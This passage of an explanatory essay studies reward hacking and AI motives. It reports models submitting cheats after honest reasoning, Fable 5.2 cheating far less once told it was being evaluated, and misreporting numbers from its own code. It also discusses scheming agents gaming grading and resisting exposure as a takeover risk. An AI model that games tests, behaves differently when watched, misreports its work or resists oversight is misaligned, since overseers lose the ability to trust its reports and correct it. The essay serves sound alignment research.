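Reasoning can become misleading even without such a penalty. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, a model reasoned honestly through a problem and then submitted a cheat. This happened more often when training penalised the model more heavily for departing from its original behaviour, although the researchers compared only a few runs. Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control the content of its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the relevant benchmark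 did not yet exist.

Even a model that writes openly about reward may not be seeking it. Turner lists several other reasons a model might write that it should do something "to get higher reward". The model might be using "reward" loosely to mean success, repeating how AI systems talk in its training data, or treating reward as a step towards some other goal.

### Changing what a model knows

A researcher can change one fact about a model's situation and see whether its choices change, instead of reading its reasoning. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice tried this with an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. One of the two conditions added an opening line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but barely changed that of its predecessor,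 Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%.

Fable 5.2 therefore used the information that someone was measuring its behaviour. A model that wanted a good evaluation would do this, and so would a schemer that wanted to look safe. But a model that tries to do what people want might also do it, if it took the line as a hint that they want honest work. To tell these motives apart, researchers would need a situation in which good behaviour conflicts with a good evaluation, like the offer to delete a colleague's files.

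The low rate is also an incomplete measure of the model's honesty. The model cheated on a flawed task from an ordinary benchmark, and in some of the tempting environments it misreported numbers that appeared in its own code. The experiments took only a couple of days, and peralice calls them very tentative.

Golechha and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat. Telling it that it was being evaluated reduced its misbehaviour more than telling it to behave well did. They are not confident in this result either, because the differences and samples were small.

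Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, approaches the question from the other side, by asking when an attempt to motivate an agent can have any effect. Suppose an agent chooses the action $a$ from a set $\mathcal A$ that maximises

$$\mathbb E[u(a,\omega)\mid I],$$

where $\omega$ is a chance event outside the agent's control and $I$ stands for the terms its operator has set. If two sets of terms leave the agent with the same available actions and the same payoffs, its best action is the same under both. The proof is one line, because the agent faces the same maximisation problem each time. The terms must also leave its beliefs about $\omega$ unchanged, and Su separately lists an agent's information as a third route by which an intervention can work.

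A budget that an agent can't spend doesn't motivate it, and neither does a permission that isn't connected to any tool. The same reasoning applies to the reward function after training. If a developer doubles every reward in the training code once a model is in use and no longer learning, the model's actions, payoffs and information don't change, so its behaviour doesn't either. During training, the same edit would change the updates and could change the model, whether or not the model knew about it. An incentive in the reward function can thus shape an agent without being part of the agent's own decision.

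Su tested the practical side in 240 runs with two language models on 60 office-style tasks. Prompts that mentioned incentives had no detectable effect on success ($p=0.62$). A policy that changed the resources available to the agent raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The policy result is weak evidence about motivation, since extra computing power can make a model more successful whatever its motivation. The prompt result fits the proposition but doesn't show that wording never matters. A single line changed how often Fable 5.2 cheated, presumably because it gave the model information about its situation.

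### How much depends on the motive

The dispute matters most for warnings of an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, has long warned that the risk is serious. One concern is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they may learn to exploit flaws in the grading.

Turner finds the evidence on reward hacking less alarming. Turner distinguishes finding unintended solutions, which is nearly all that developers observe, from seeking the reward signal for its own sake, and cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which models rarely altered their reward. That experiment covers only one form of reward-seeking. A model could also leave the signal alone and choose ordinary actions in order to get reward.

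*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains why the difference matters for the risk of a takeover. A capable agent with a general desire for reward and an agent with a patchwork of habits suited to its training tasks might both cheat on the same coding test today. But the first would have reason to seek reward in ways that no one had seen in training, while the second would probably not pursue an unprecedented strategy competently.

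Christiano's concern also applies to agents that don't value reward for its own sake. An agent that wants to appear successful, or a schemer that needs good scores for now, would also game its grading and might resist people who could expose it. Evidence against pure reward-seeking is therefore a reason to worry less about that motive, but not about the others. However, a high rate of cheating doesn't establish that a model has any of these broader motives.

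Turner has described a result that would refute the prediction. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no instruction to maximise reward, would have to produce a system that chooses a higher reward signal over finishing the task when it can't have both. The system would have to choose this way more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also try to influence the signal itself. Turner also set a harder test, in which this behaviour would have to appear even in a model that had never read about AI systems that seek reward.
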